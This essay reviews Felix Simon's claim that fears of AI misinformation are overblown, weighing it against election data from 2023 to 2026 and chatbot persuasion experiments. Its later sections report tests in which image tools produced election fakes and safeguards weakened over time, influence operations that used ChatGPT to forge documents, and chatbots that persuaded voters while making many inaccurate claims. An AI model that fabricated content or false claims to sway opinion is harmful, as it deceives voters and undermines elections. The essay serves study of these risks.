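# Felix M. Simon's argument that fears of AI-driven misinformation are overblown

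## The 2023 article and its three arguments

Felix M. Simon is a researcher at the University of Oxford who studies artificial intelligence and the news. In October 2023, he and two co-authors argued that fears about generative AI's effect on misinformation are overblown. Misinformation is any false or misleading information, including disinformation, which is meant to deceive. Generative AI produces new text, images, audio or video on request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one type, large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text.

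Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made the argument in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review that predicted "at best modest effects" from generative AI. Simon was then a doctoral researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute and later became Research Fellow in AI and News at Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism. Altay worked at the University of Zurich. Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the Institut Jean Nicod in Paris, holds that people are much less gullible than most of us think. *Fears about the impact of Generative AI on misinformation are overblown* (Simon, 2023), a press release issued two weeks before the British government's AI Safety Summit, presented the article as a sceptical contribution to the debate on regulation.

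Simon and his co-authors quoted, and doubted, warnings of a "misinformation nightmare" and of "tech-enabled Armageddon". Joshua Tucker, who co-directs New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, explained his concern in July 2023 in The Hill's *AI could create a disinformation nightmare in the 2024 election*. He argued that social media had already removed the cost of spreading falsehoods, which once took a printing press or a broadcaster, and that AI was now removing the cost of having somebody write the fake story or doctor the photograph. Tucker thought the combination "should have everyone concerned". He worried more about text than about images, because a watermark or metadata can label an image, while anyone can cut and paste text from one program to another.

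Simon and his co-authors sorted warnings about AI and misinformation into four kinds: AI might increase the quantity of misinformation, improve its quality, or personalise it, and chatbots might misinform people by accident. In their article, they responded to the first three.

### Quantity, quality and personalisation

Simon, Altay and Mercier answered the argument about quantity by comparing the supply of misinformation with the demand for it. Extra supply raises consumption only if supply was short before, or if some demand had gone unmet, and they saw no evidence of either. Misinformation was already cheap to make and free to read, and a great deal of it went unnoticed online. They also thought it unlikely that many people were looking for falsehoods and failing to find them, especially as the details of a false story matter less to its audience than the broad narrative it supports. Conspiracy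 theories illustrate the role of demand, since people can find them online anywhere in the world, yet they are more popular in more corrupt countries.

According to the article, a small, very active group consumes most misinformation, while the average internet user sees very little. Low trust in institutions and strong partisanship distinguish this group. Limited attention also restricts how much misinformation people can take in, and a false post that nobody sees has no effect.

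This is a strong answer to Tucker. If misinformation is already very easy to produce and mostly ignored, making it even easier to produce should change little. Later work also supports the part about motive. *Friends as Sensors* (2026), a study of news sharing on X (formerly Twitter), attributes the sharing of fake news to hostility toward the other political side, whatever a user's position in the network. However, well-connected users did show more misinformation once the researchers weighted posts by reach.

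The argument about attention is less secure, because a new kind of fake may compete for finite attention better than the old kinds. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) counts a misinformation post as viral if its retweets, favourites and replies put it in the top 1% for the month. It then divides the AI-generated share of viral posts by the AI-generated share of all the posts, so a result of 1 would mean that AI items go viral as often as the rest. The result was 1.56 for images and 1.25 for video. AI fakes therefore get more than their share of attention, but only relative to other misinformation. If they mostly displace older fakes, total exposure to misinformation need not rise, and Simon's conclusion still holds.

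The authors' argument about quality started with the fact that Photoshop has long let people make convincing fakes. Producers of misinformation may have good reasons not to make them, since a polished item can look less authentic or be less accessible than a rough one. Fact-checkers in 2023 struggled less with deepfakes (realistic fake audio, images or video made with AI) than with cheapfakes, which need no AI and are made by cropping real footage, slowing it down or giving it a false caption. Besides, if most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets, they will never see the improved fakes. Reliable news organisations can also use the same tools to improve their work. The authors thought the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing authentic evidence as fake, depended more on partisanship and existing trust than on technology.

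The worry about personalisation concerns microtargeting, which means using personal data to choose narrow groups or individuals and tailor messages to them. Simon and his co-authors replied that generative AI writes messages but does not deliver them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) had already argued in *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* that getting misinformation into people's feeds costs far more than creating it, and that generative AI does not lower that cost. Tucker had also said that platforms would remain the means of spreading it. Studies of political advertising had found that tailoring had small effects that varied with context, partly because many people pay no attention to the messages. Simon and his co-authors added that LLMs held no direct information about their users, which limited how personal the content could be. This point described the products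 of 2023 and is the part of the argument most vulnerable to technical change.

The authors placed the warnings in a long line of moral panics about new media and suggested that the third-person effect, the tendency to think that other people are more easily influenced by media than oneself, helps to drive them. Someone who feels immune to a fake video but assumes that the neighbours will fall for it will overrate the danger. The effect may well explain some of the alarm, but only the evidence on exposure and persuasion can show that the alarm is mistaken, since people with a biased view of their neighbours may still be right about a technology. The authors raised the effect for a practical reason, arguing that excessive warnings can lower trust in accurate news and draw attention away from other harms of generative AI, such as nonconsensual pornography and scams.

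### The 20-to-100 calculation

The article argues that, because misleading content is so rare, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than the appeal of reliable content to tip the scales in misinformation's favour. It takes this figure from *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* (Acerbi, Altay and Mercier, 2022), which treated 1 to 5% as the realistic range for misinformation's share of the news people consume.

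The ratio follows from that share. Call the share $p$. Suppose AI leads people to accept an extra $m$ percentage points of the misinformation they meet, and an extra $r$ percentage points of the reliable news. The balance of reliable over false items that people accept then changes by

$$(1-p)\,r - p\,m$$

and this is negative only if $m/r > (1-p)/p$. When misinformation is 5% of consumption, the threshold is 0.95/0.05, or 19. When it is 1%, the threshold is 99. Rounded, these are the article's 20 and 100.

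Acerbi, Altay and Mercier had built a simulation on the same idea. Its 1,000 simulated people accepted on average 60% of reliable news and 30% of misinformation, and their score was the number of reliable items accepted minus the number of false ones. When misinformation made up 5% of the items, cutting its acceptance from 30% to zero improved the score about as much as raising acceptance of reliable news from 60% to 61%. (Arithmetic on the averages alone gives a rise of 1.6 percentage points instead of one, which is still tiny.) They also let misinformation erode trust in reliable news. Even when they made that erosion a hundred times stronger than the opposite effect, the simulated people were still more likely to accept reliable news than misinformation.

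There are several reasons to doubt that misinformation must outweigh reliable news to do harm. One is that the ratio of reliable news to misinformation supports the argument only if AI makes reliable news more appealing. If AI raises acceptance of reliable news by one point, then at 5% prevalence, acceptance of misinformation has to rise by 19 points before the balance worsens. If the gain for reliable news is a tenth of a point, a rise of 1.9 points is enough, and if there is no gain, any increase in misinformation's appeal worsens the balance. In 2023, the gain for reliable news was a hope about how AI might help journalists.

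The score also gives every item the same weight. Acerbi and his co-authors acknowledged that their model leaves out misinformation so damaging that it matters even if very few people believe it. They replied that a piece of reliable information could counter any piece of misinformation, so great harm from the misinformation would imply great benefit from the reliable information, and that much apparently dangerous misinformation seems to have minimal effects. The first reply seems weak to the extent that a correction has to reach the person who saw the falsehood. If a parent reads nineteen accurate reports about football and interest rates and one false report about a vaccine, 95% of what the parent reads is reliable, but none of the accurate reports corrects the false one.

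Finally, 1 to 5% is an average, and the article stresses that a small group consumes most of the misinformation. For someone who gets half of their news from unreliable sources, the threshold is 1. The calculation is a good reason to doubt that AI-made falsehoods will dominate the average person's news, but it doesn't put an upper limit on the harm they could do.

### What the authors conceded or set aside

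Simon and his co-authors relied mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies with competitive media. They said they could not rule out larger effects elsewhere, whether negative or positive. This is a big gap, since much of the world's population lives outside the countries researchers have measured.

Simon and his colleagues also credited the rarity of misinformation in rich democracies to the work of journalists, fact-checkers and other experts, and expected generative AI to create new problems for these people. If their work keeps exposure low, any forecast that exposure will stay low depends on that work continuing and keeping up with the new problems.

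Simon and his co-authors put the fourth worry, accidental errors by chatbots, outside the scope of the commentary. They allowed that some tools would probably mislead people with low online literacy, but they saw no clear route from the mistakes of well-intentioned users to a significant risk for society. They noted that GPT-4 avoided many of the errors of earlier models, and they expected publishers to control the use of AI in their newsrooms, though some might fail to.

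A footnote mentions the possibility that chatbots could pose as real people on social media, form relationships with users at scale, and only then feed them misinformation. The authors called this "entirely speculative" and did not discuss it. It deserved more discussion because the argument about delivery costs doesn't address it. A chatbot that already has someone's attention and trust doesn't need to buy a place in that person's feed.

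### The dispute over how much misinformation people see

Most of the article depends on the premise that exposure is low. A June 2024 review in Nature by Ceren Budak, Brendan Nyhan, David Rothschild, Emily Thorson and Duncan Watts strongly supports this premise. According to Reissman's *What Public Discourse Gets Wrong About Misinformation Online* (2024), they found that false and radical content reaches only a small fraction of people, mostly those who seek it out, and that recommendation algorithms tend to push users toward more moderate material. They also showed how raw totals mislead. Facebook reported in 2017 that posts by Russian trolls had reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election, but those posts made up about 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. Rothschild told Undark in *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024) that people who come to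 YouTube for baking videos and end up at Nazi websites are "very, very rare".

Brookings' *Misunderstood mechanics*, written with the 2024 elections in view, agreed that online misinformation had mattered less than its press coverage suggested, but still expected generative AI to change how people produce and spread it, perhaps profoundly.

Other researchers rejected the premise. Ullrich Ecker and colleagues published a commentary on misinformation as a threat to democracy in the same issue of Nature as the review. *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored* (Ecker, Tay and colleagues, 2024) then argued that prevalence is far from negligible under "reasonably inclusive definitions", and that misinformation has causal effects on important beliefs and behaviours. Its co-author Sander van der Linden, a Cambridge psychologist, debated Mercier on Undark's *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?*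 (2024). Neither disputed that fake news in the narrow sense, meaning fabricated stories that look like real news, makes up 1 to 5% of news consumption. But van der Linden said that if misleading content counts as well, the figure for health information may be 20 or 30% of what people see in their feeds. At 20%, the threshold in the calculation above falls from 19 to 4.

The best evidence for counting misleading content comes from a study of COVID-19 vaccine stories on Facebook, which Jennifer Allen, Watts and David Rand published in Science in 2024. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) reports that they showed thousands of survey participants headlines from 130 stories and measured the effect on their intention to get vaccinated. They used the results to predict the persuasive effect of all 13,206 vaccine-related links widely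 viewed on Facebook in the first three months of the rollout, and combined each prediction with the number of people who had seen the link.

Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation did the most damage per view but drew only 0.3% of 2.7 billion views. Unflagged content that cast doubt on the vaccine reduced vaccination intentions 46 times as much in total as the flagged links did. One headline from a well-regarded outlet, about a doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination, received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together. In an exploratory estimate, the researchers calculated that the sceptical content prevented up to 3 million vaccinations. That figure is rough because it extrapolates from survey respondents' stated intentions. The difference in reach comes from Facebook's own data and is much more certain.

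Watts is an author of both this study and the Nature review, and the two are compatible. The vaccine study partly supports Simon, because outright falsehoods had little reach and the headline that spread furthest came from an established newsroom during a rollout that began before ChatGPT existed. But it weakens any inference from "rare" to "harmless". The 2022 paper by Acerbi, Altay and Mercier defines misinformation by its source, so a misleading headline from a reputable outlet counts in their model as reliable information. Mercier also makes the more general point that advertising, political campaigns and religious proselytising all have very small effects on people, but a small effect multiplied by billions of views can be large. In Scientific American's *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away ‘Fake News’*, Allen and Rand concluded that the dispute "largely hinges on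 definitions".

Estimates of how common misinformation is depend partly on what researchers count as the whole. The fact-checking organisation Science Feedback and its partners measured misinformation on six platforms in France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia. Science Feedback's *What our first measurement says about disinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports a share of about 20% on TikTok, 13% on Facebook, 11% on X, 8% on Instagram and YouTube, and 2% on LinkedIn. Its *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) reports consistent results from a second round in October 2025, which covered some 3.3 million posts.

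These shares are not directly comparable with the 1 to 5% estimates because they describe only posts on public-interest topics, weighted by how many people saw them. The second round covered the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. If such posts made up a tenth of what a TikTok user watches, and 20% of them contained misinformation, that would be 2% of everything the user watches. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (2026) also reports that the keywords researchers use to collect posts affect such estimates more than disagreement among the people who label them. Still, the European figures cover individual posts, which the older source-based estimates leave out, along with group chats and memes. People who follow these topics on TikTok probably see much more misinformation than the 1 to 5% estimates suggest.

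Van der Linden also argued that disinformation can matter even if average exposure is low, because a few percentage points decide some elections and a campaign needs to sway only a vulnerable subgroup. Mercier replied that the people who consume misinformation mostly believe its message already. He argued that those who stormed the US Capitol in January 2021 had strong views about Donald Trump and sought out media that confirmed them. Van der Linden asked where such views come from, if not partly from earlier misinformation.

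The argument about supply and demand works best if demand is independent of supply. Mercier and van der Linden disagreed about how this applied to Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper in The Lancet, which falsely linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. Mercier said that wide media coverage had not lowered vaccination rates, while van der Linden said there had been a massive drop in Britain. Undark's fact-check confirmed a drop in Britain and found that claims of vaccine injury had risen in the United States. As Mercier pointed out, unease about vaccines is much older than 1998, so existing demand does not easily explain a fall that followed the paper. However, Wakefield's claim had the backing of a leading medical journal and later the press, which generative AI does not provide.

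## The elections since 2023 as a test

The 2024 elections were the first large test of Simon's argument. Close to half the world's population had the chance to vote that year, and prominent people expected AI to do visible damage. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said in June 2023 that the 2024 elections "are going to be a mess" because social media was not protecting people from false AI content. The New Republic quoted him alongside the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who warned of a "political earthquake". The AI researcher Oren Etzioni worried about fabricated scenes of a run on the banks and described himself as "completely terrified". But in The Information, technologists who had worked on hundreds of American campaigns predicted a smaller and more nuanced effect.

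Simon, Keegan McBride (who studies AI and government) and Altay judged in *AI's impact on elections is being overblown* (2024) that the alarming forecasts had so far been wrong. MIT Technology Review published the article on 3 September 2024, two months before the US presidential election. Its main evidence came from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, which had examined more than 100 national elections since 2023 and found AI interference in 19. The institute saw no clear sign that candidates had done much better or worse than polls suggested. Nineteen is not a tiny share of these elections, so the argument depends mostly on the comparison with polls. Simon and his co-authors also cited Meta's statement that AI gave covert operators only "incremental" gains, but acknowledged that Meta had an interest in playing the problem down.

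They then predicted that the pattern would probably not change in the year's remaining elections, including the American one. The prediction held in the US election, and PolitiFact titled its review of the campaign *Not the AI election*.

### The 2025 essay

*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), a long essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, develops the 2023 article. It deals with broadly democratic countries and answers six arguments. The first three, about the quantity, quality and personalisation of misinformation, come from the 2023 article. The fourth is that voters will get wrong or one-sided information from chatbots, an argument the 2023 article had set aside. The fifth is that realistic fakes will leave people unsure what is real. The sixth is that people will form close relationships with AI systems, which could then influence their votes.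 A similar idea appeared in the 2023 article, but only in a footnote.

The authors' general reply is that elections depend mostly on other things, such as partisanship, identity and material circumstances, and that persuading voters is hard with any tool. On the quantity of AI content, they largely repeat the argument about demand, but they also consider whether a flood of such content could degrade public debate without changing anyone's vote. They doubt it, because most people rely on a few trusted sources, and those sources would ruin their reputations by using AI to mislead. They accept that AI content could matter more where little other information circulates.

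Simon's position on quality changed. In 2023, he and his co-authors stressed that reliable publishers could use the same tools as everyone else. *Don't Panic (Yet)* instead assumes that cheaper and faster high-quality output will help producers of misinformation proportionally more. News organisations already have more money for polished work, so each saving is worth less to them. They also have to protect their standing with audiences who are sceptical of AI, while people who fabricate stories have little reputation to lose.

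This concession makes the 20-to-100 calculation less reassuring, because the calculation depends on AI also making reliable news more appealing. Simon and his co-authors think it matters little because, as they argued in 2023, crude fakes already satisfy people who want the story. They add that trust depends more on the source than on the quality of the footage. A shaky phone video from the BBC will convince more people than a polished clip from an unknown account, and AI can do little to make the unknown account trustworthy.

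As in 2023, Simon and Altay expect AI to add little to the liar's dividend, since politicians denied embarrassing evidence long before AI, but they accept that the risk is real. They cite experiments by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues as limited evidence that such denials can work. In those experiments, politicians who falsely dismissed a scandal as misinformation gained support when the evidence was a written report, but mostly not when it was a video. The experiments were done before today's video generators existed, so they cannot show whether video is still that hard to deny.

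In a small German experiment cited in the essay, exposure to deepfakes lowered the credibility that participants gave to every type of media, even after the researchers told them the content was fake. The essay counters that people may respond by choosing their sources more carefully, which would favour established outlets. That seems plausible, but it would not help an unknown bystander who films a real abuse of power. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, still considered the dismissal of real evidence a bigger worry than deception.

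### What the counts can show

The essay's evidence about actual elections comes mainly from counts by researchers, fact-checkers and Meta. Logically Facts is a fact-checking organisation, and the News Literacy Project is an American non-profit that tracked election misinformation.

| Where | What the count covers | AI-made items |
|---|---|---|
| UK general election, 2024 | Viral disinformation and deepfakes that the Alan Turing Institute confirmed | 16 cases |
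| EU and French elections, 2024 | The same | 11 cases |
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages, from a collection of 2 million messages | Fewer than two dozen, about 1% |
| Logically Facts | 1,695 fact-checks | 1.35%, about 23 |
| United States, 2024 | The News Literacy Project's examples of election misinformation | About 6% |
| Bangladesh | Content that professional fact-checkers examined | 1.9% |
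| Meta's platforms, worldwide | Fact-checked misinformation during the 2024 elections | Less than 1% |

The essay gives no total number of viral falsehoods to compare the British and European figures with. The other figures are all low, despite differences in country and method. In South Africa, too, researchers found that most misleading content consisted of false headlines, allegations of fraud and images taken out of context. If AI fakes had spread on the scale forecast in 2023, these numbers should have been higher.

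Low influence is harder to establish. A count includes a fake only if someone notices it, checks it and recognises that AI made it. Fact-checkers cannot check everything, and they have little chance of proving that a chatbot wrote a particular post. The counts are therefore a fair guide to conspicuous images, audio and video, but a poor guide to AI-written text, Tucker's main worry in 2023.

The tallies also count an item with a hundred views the same as one with ten million. Simon and Altay cite a study by Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs of 91,452 misleading posts on X, all corrected through Community Notes, the platform's system of user-written notes. AI-generated misinformation was more often entertaining and more positive in tone than the rest. Simon and Altay use this finding to argue that little AI content is a serious attempt to convince voters. But Drolsbach and Pröllochs also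 found that these posts were more likely to go viral, although they tended to come from smaller accounts, and that they were slightly less believable and less harmful.

Greater virality raises AI's share of attention above its share of items, but probably not by enough to make AI more than a minor source of election misinformation. *The Synthetic Media Shift* found a virality ratio of 1.56 for AI images. Applying that ratio would raise the Logically Facts figure from 1.35% to about 2% and the News Literacy Project's from 6% to about 9%. These are only rough estimates because the calculation mixes different data.

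Counts of deception also leave out some of what campaigns did with AI. Kapoor and Narayanan examined a collection of election uses of AI from around the world and found that half were not deceptive. NPR (2024) reported that Indonesia's Golkar party made a video in which the dictator Suharto, who died in 2008, endorsed its candidates. Suharto's son-in-law, whom Golkar supported, later won the presidency. Viewers presumably knew that Suharto was dead, so the video's appeal lay in emotion and nostalgia.

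A single fake can also matter more than a count of fakes suggests, and Slovakia is the usual example. Two days before the parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, a fake audio clip went viral in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with a journalist. It spread during the legal silence before the election, when Slovak media and politicians had little freedom to respond. Progressive Slovakia then lost to Smer, the party of the pro-Russian Robert Fico, by about 18% to 23%.

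Some commentators called Slovakia's election the first to be swung by a deepfake. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik, whom Simon and Altay quote, called this account "reductive" because it ignored public demand for Fico's message. The essay points to distrust of institutions and pro-Russian feeling in Slovakia, which could explain both why Fico won and why people were ready to believe the clip. The margin also makes a decisive effect less likely. To account for a gap of five percentage points, the clip would have had to move about 2.5% of all voters from Šimečka to Fico, or about 5% from Šimečka to other parties, which is a lot for one recording in two days. It could still have had a smaller effect, which would have been enough to decide a closer election.

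Simon and Altay argue that if AI had swayed voters en masse, even poor data would have shown it, for example as a gap between polls and results. This is convincing for large effects, but polls commonly miss by a few points, so they could not reveal a shift of one point. Simon and Altay accept a limit of this kind, writing that the evidence "rules out strong, measurable effects" but leaves room for subtler ones, and they ask for much better data.

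### Why alarm spread, and what it costs

The essay explains the alarm as the latest round of what the psychologist Amy Orben calls the "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics", in which each new technology sets off the same overreaction. Technology companies can benefit even from frightening claims, which make their products look powerful. Journalists and policymakers often treat computer scientists as the main authorities on AI, although knowing how to build a system doesn't make someone an expert on how voters behave. Bold predictions attract more attention and funding than cautious ones. Politicians want to be seen acting, and may find it easier to blame technology than to fix institutions. There is also a good reason to act early, because a technology is easier to shape before it becomes entrenched.

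Simon and Altay add that some of the concern is genuine and comes from experience. People who have watched governments or extremists use digital technology against them have good reason to expect worse from AI. This is in tension with the charge of panic, since the essay has the least evidence on autocracies and partly free countries. Simon and Altay reply that AI does not need to make a difference where a regime has already fixed the outcome, but they also call for more research there.

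They see three main dangers in excessive alarm. It can distract people from other harms of AI, as the 2023 article had warned, and from older threats to elections, such as voter suppression and the intimidation of officials. Governments may respond with broad laws that restrict legitimate speech. And people who believe that AI manipulates elections may stop trusting the results. In one American survey that the essay cites, four in five respondents worried about AI's role in election misinformation, and those who consumed more news about AI worried more. This is only a correlation, and people who were already worried may seek out such news.

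Simon and his co-authors expect these harms to be small compared with the other causes of declining trust. They also concede that the warnings may have done some good and that, in the long run, overreacting may do less harm than underreacting. According to PolitiFact, sixteen US states passed laws on AI in elections and campaigns before the 2024 vote, and officials prepared voters for fakes. If those precautions helped, the people who raised the alarm deserve some credit for the calm of 2024, which complicates using that year's elections to test whether their fears were overblown.

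### The 2026 midterms

Warnings about AI returned before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. R Street Institute's *AI and Elections* acknowledged that AI had done far less in 2024 than people feared, but suggested that better tools could make 2026 the year of serious harm. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports a March poll by Marist University in which 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms.

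Campaigns used AI on a large scale in the 2026 US midterms. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counted at least 164 political ads that campaigns and other groups had made or enhanced with AI by early September. In October, the project raised its count to 220 ads costing more than $137 million, up from $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. It considered even this figure "almost certainly" too low because AI is hard to detect, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reported that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure.

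Some of the ads showed real candidates in invented scenes. PolitiFact described one in which a lifelike James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, stood in the street as a dishevelled preacher with a sign reading "God is nonbinary". Xinhua described another that showed the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed laughing at a card that read "Celebrate 9/11".

Because of these ads, two of the essay's reasons for calm no longer held. Simon and Altay had argued that campaigns' limited use of AI for persuasion in 2024 necessarily limited its effects, and that most AI content would have difficulty reaching an audience. In 2026, campaigns paid to show AI content to voters. The essay's remaining argument was that political advertising rarely changes many votes, whether people or AI make it.

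Safeguards on the tools were weak as well. In August 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, published *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?*, a brief based on tests that began in February. In *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, Ahmed (2026) describes how he and his colleagues gave six chatbots false claims from election deniers' social media feeds. All six declined to endorse the claims, even under pressure, though some made smaller factual errors.

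Images, audio and video gave much worse results. Every tool the researchers tested produced convincing fakes, including a picture of an invented raid on people registering voters and a memo on federal letterhead that put the number of ineligible voters in the millions. Most chatbots failed to recognise the fakes as AI-made, even when they had generated the images themselves. When the researchers repeated the image tests in October, Gemini had dropped its visible watermark, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April. ChatGPT had improved and now returned cartoons. The study is good evidence that anyone could make election fakes cheaply, a point Simon had accepted since 2023. It did not measure how many voters saw such fakes or believed them.

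Two foreign campaigns are a harder test of the argument about trusted sources. The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) covered OpenAI's account of them in October. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. Ahmed notes that Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the writing seemed so authentic that "legitimate outlets" published it. The Russian operators ran a research centre in Latin America as a front, apparently with local staff who did not know whom they worked for, and used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials.

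According to the essay, AI can do little to make a source more trustworthy. The Iranian case suggests that operators can get around this limit by using AI to produce work good enough for a trusted outlet to publish. However, the outlets were small or medium-sized, and the Iranians' AI-written comments on social media appeared to draw little attention. Official denials show that people noticed the Russian claims, but not that the claims changed anyone's vote. Both operations also relied on old methods, such as false identities and front organisations.

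The findings from after the vote mostly support Simon's argument. In *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, Deck (2026) reports that Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the ads. The $187 million compares with total spending of more than $15 billion in the 2024 cycle. Republicans then suffered heavy losses, and Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won in Texas. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) concluded that the ads had not changed voters' minds but would probably remain in use.

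The results are strong evidence that AI ads could not rescue a party in a bad year, but weaker evidence that the ads had no effect, because nobody knows how the same races would have gone without them. Talarico, for example, might have won by more. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios before the vote that an ad can leave viewers with bad feelings about a candidate even when they know it is synthetic.

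The ads may also have hurt the side that paid for them. Talarico ran a commercial in which he walked past television sets showing the attacks on him and said he didn't need AI because the truth about his opponent, Ken Paxton, was "bad enough". Shuham (2026), in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*, reported that Democrats mostly avoided AI ads and used Republicans' AI ads as proof that Republicans did not care about the truth. If that worked, the net effect could be small because larger effects in opposite directions offset each other. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in ads and had much left to try.

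## Experiments on persuasion by chatbots, and Simon's reply

In 2023, Simon and his co-authors treated AI's power to persuade as unproven. The evidence available to them mostly concerned one-way messages, such as political ads. Experiments in which people discuss politics with a chatbot are a harder test of their position, because a chatbot can answer objections and a finding that ads barely work may not apply to it.

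### How far chatbots move opinions

Much of the evidence comes from two studies published in December 2025, one in Science and one in Nature. In the Science study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 LLMs. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers told the model which side to argue, then compared the participants' final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

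The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok-3 by about 9. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

In the Nature study, Hause Lin and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,000 Americans to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to Bailey and Torres (2025) in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The team also ran experiments on elections in Canada and Poland. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that potential voters in all three countries moved towards the candidate they liked less.

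The American effect is much smaller than the effects in the Science study, probably because people have firmer views about a presidential candidate than about most policies. That fits Simon's view that deeply held political beliefs are hard to change, although 3.9 points is still a lot for six minutes of conversation.

*Don't Panic (Yet)* accepted that chatbots can change opinions but argued that they are not necessarily more effective than the best existing messages. It relied partly on *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, in which Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found two Claude models about as persuasive as videos and real campaign ads.

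Newer models have made that result out of date. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports experiments with 19,145 people in which talking to a chatbot raised support for giving undocumented immigrants in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. On the minimum wage, the chatbots had more than twice the effect of an ad, although the researchers had to take the ad's effect from their earlier study because of a technical fault.

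Chatbots were also more persuasive than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

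When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. A conversation in the last weeks of a campaign could therefore matter on election day, but one held the previous winter would have little effect by then.

### Facts, personalisation and accuracy

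Fears about microtargeting spread after the scandal over the data firm Cambridge Analytica and its role in the 2016 US presidential election and Britain's EU referendum the same year. In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, an opinion article for Transformer, Simon argues that later research largely debunked the firm's supposed powers and that AI has given the myth "a new lease of life".

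The Science study strongly supports him on this point. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models a participant's initial view and the reasons for it, and trained others on personal data that also included age, gender and party affiliation. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, and no personalisation method added more than one point. In 2023, Simon and his co-authors had based their argument partly on the fact that LLMs held no direct information about their users. Their conclusion now looks stronger than that premise, because even models with such information were only slightly more persuasive.

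However, any chatbot adapts to its user during a conversation. The experiment measured what personal data added to this adaptation, so it does not show that a generic script would work just as well.

Simon and Altay also gave practical reasons to doubt microtargeting. Voter data is incomplete and goes out of date, and campaigns that pay for targeted ads mostly choose their audience by a single criterion, such as gender. People often dislike messages that are too obviously tailored to them, and a tailored message from a party they already oppose can backfire.

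Factual claims mattered much more than personalisation. The Science team told the models to use one of eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to a person's moral values. Telling them to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.

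The contest with debaters points to the same explanation. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to replies as short and slow as the debaters', it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. But the pattern does not hold for every model. Chen, Kalla and Le found that an instruction to use information cut GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7.

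Many of the chatbots' claims were inaccurate. Fact-checkers for the Science study rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when the model was told to focus on information and 78% under other instructions. Lin's team also found problems with accuracy. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that these were worse when chatbots argued for right-wing positions.

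The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the Science team told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but became no more persuasive. Falsehoods did not reduce persuasion either. In the experiments with debaters, participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

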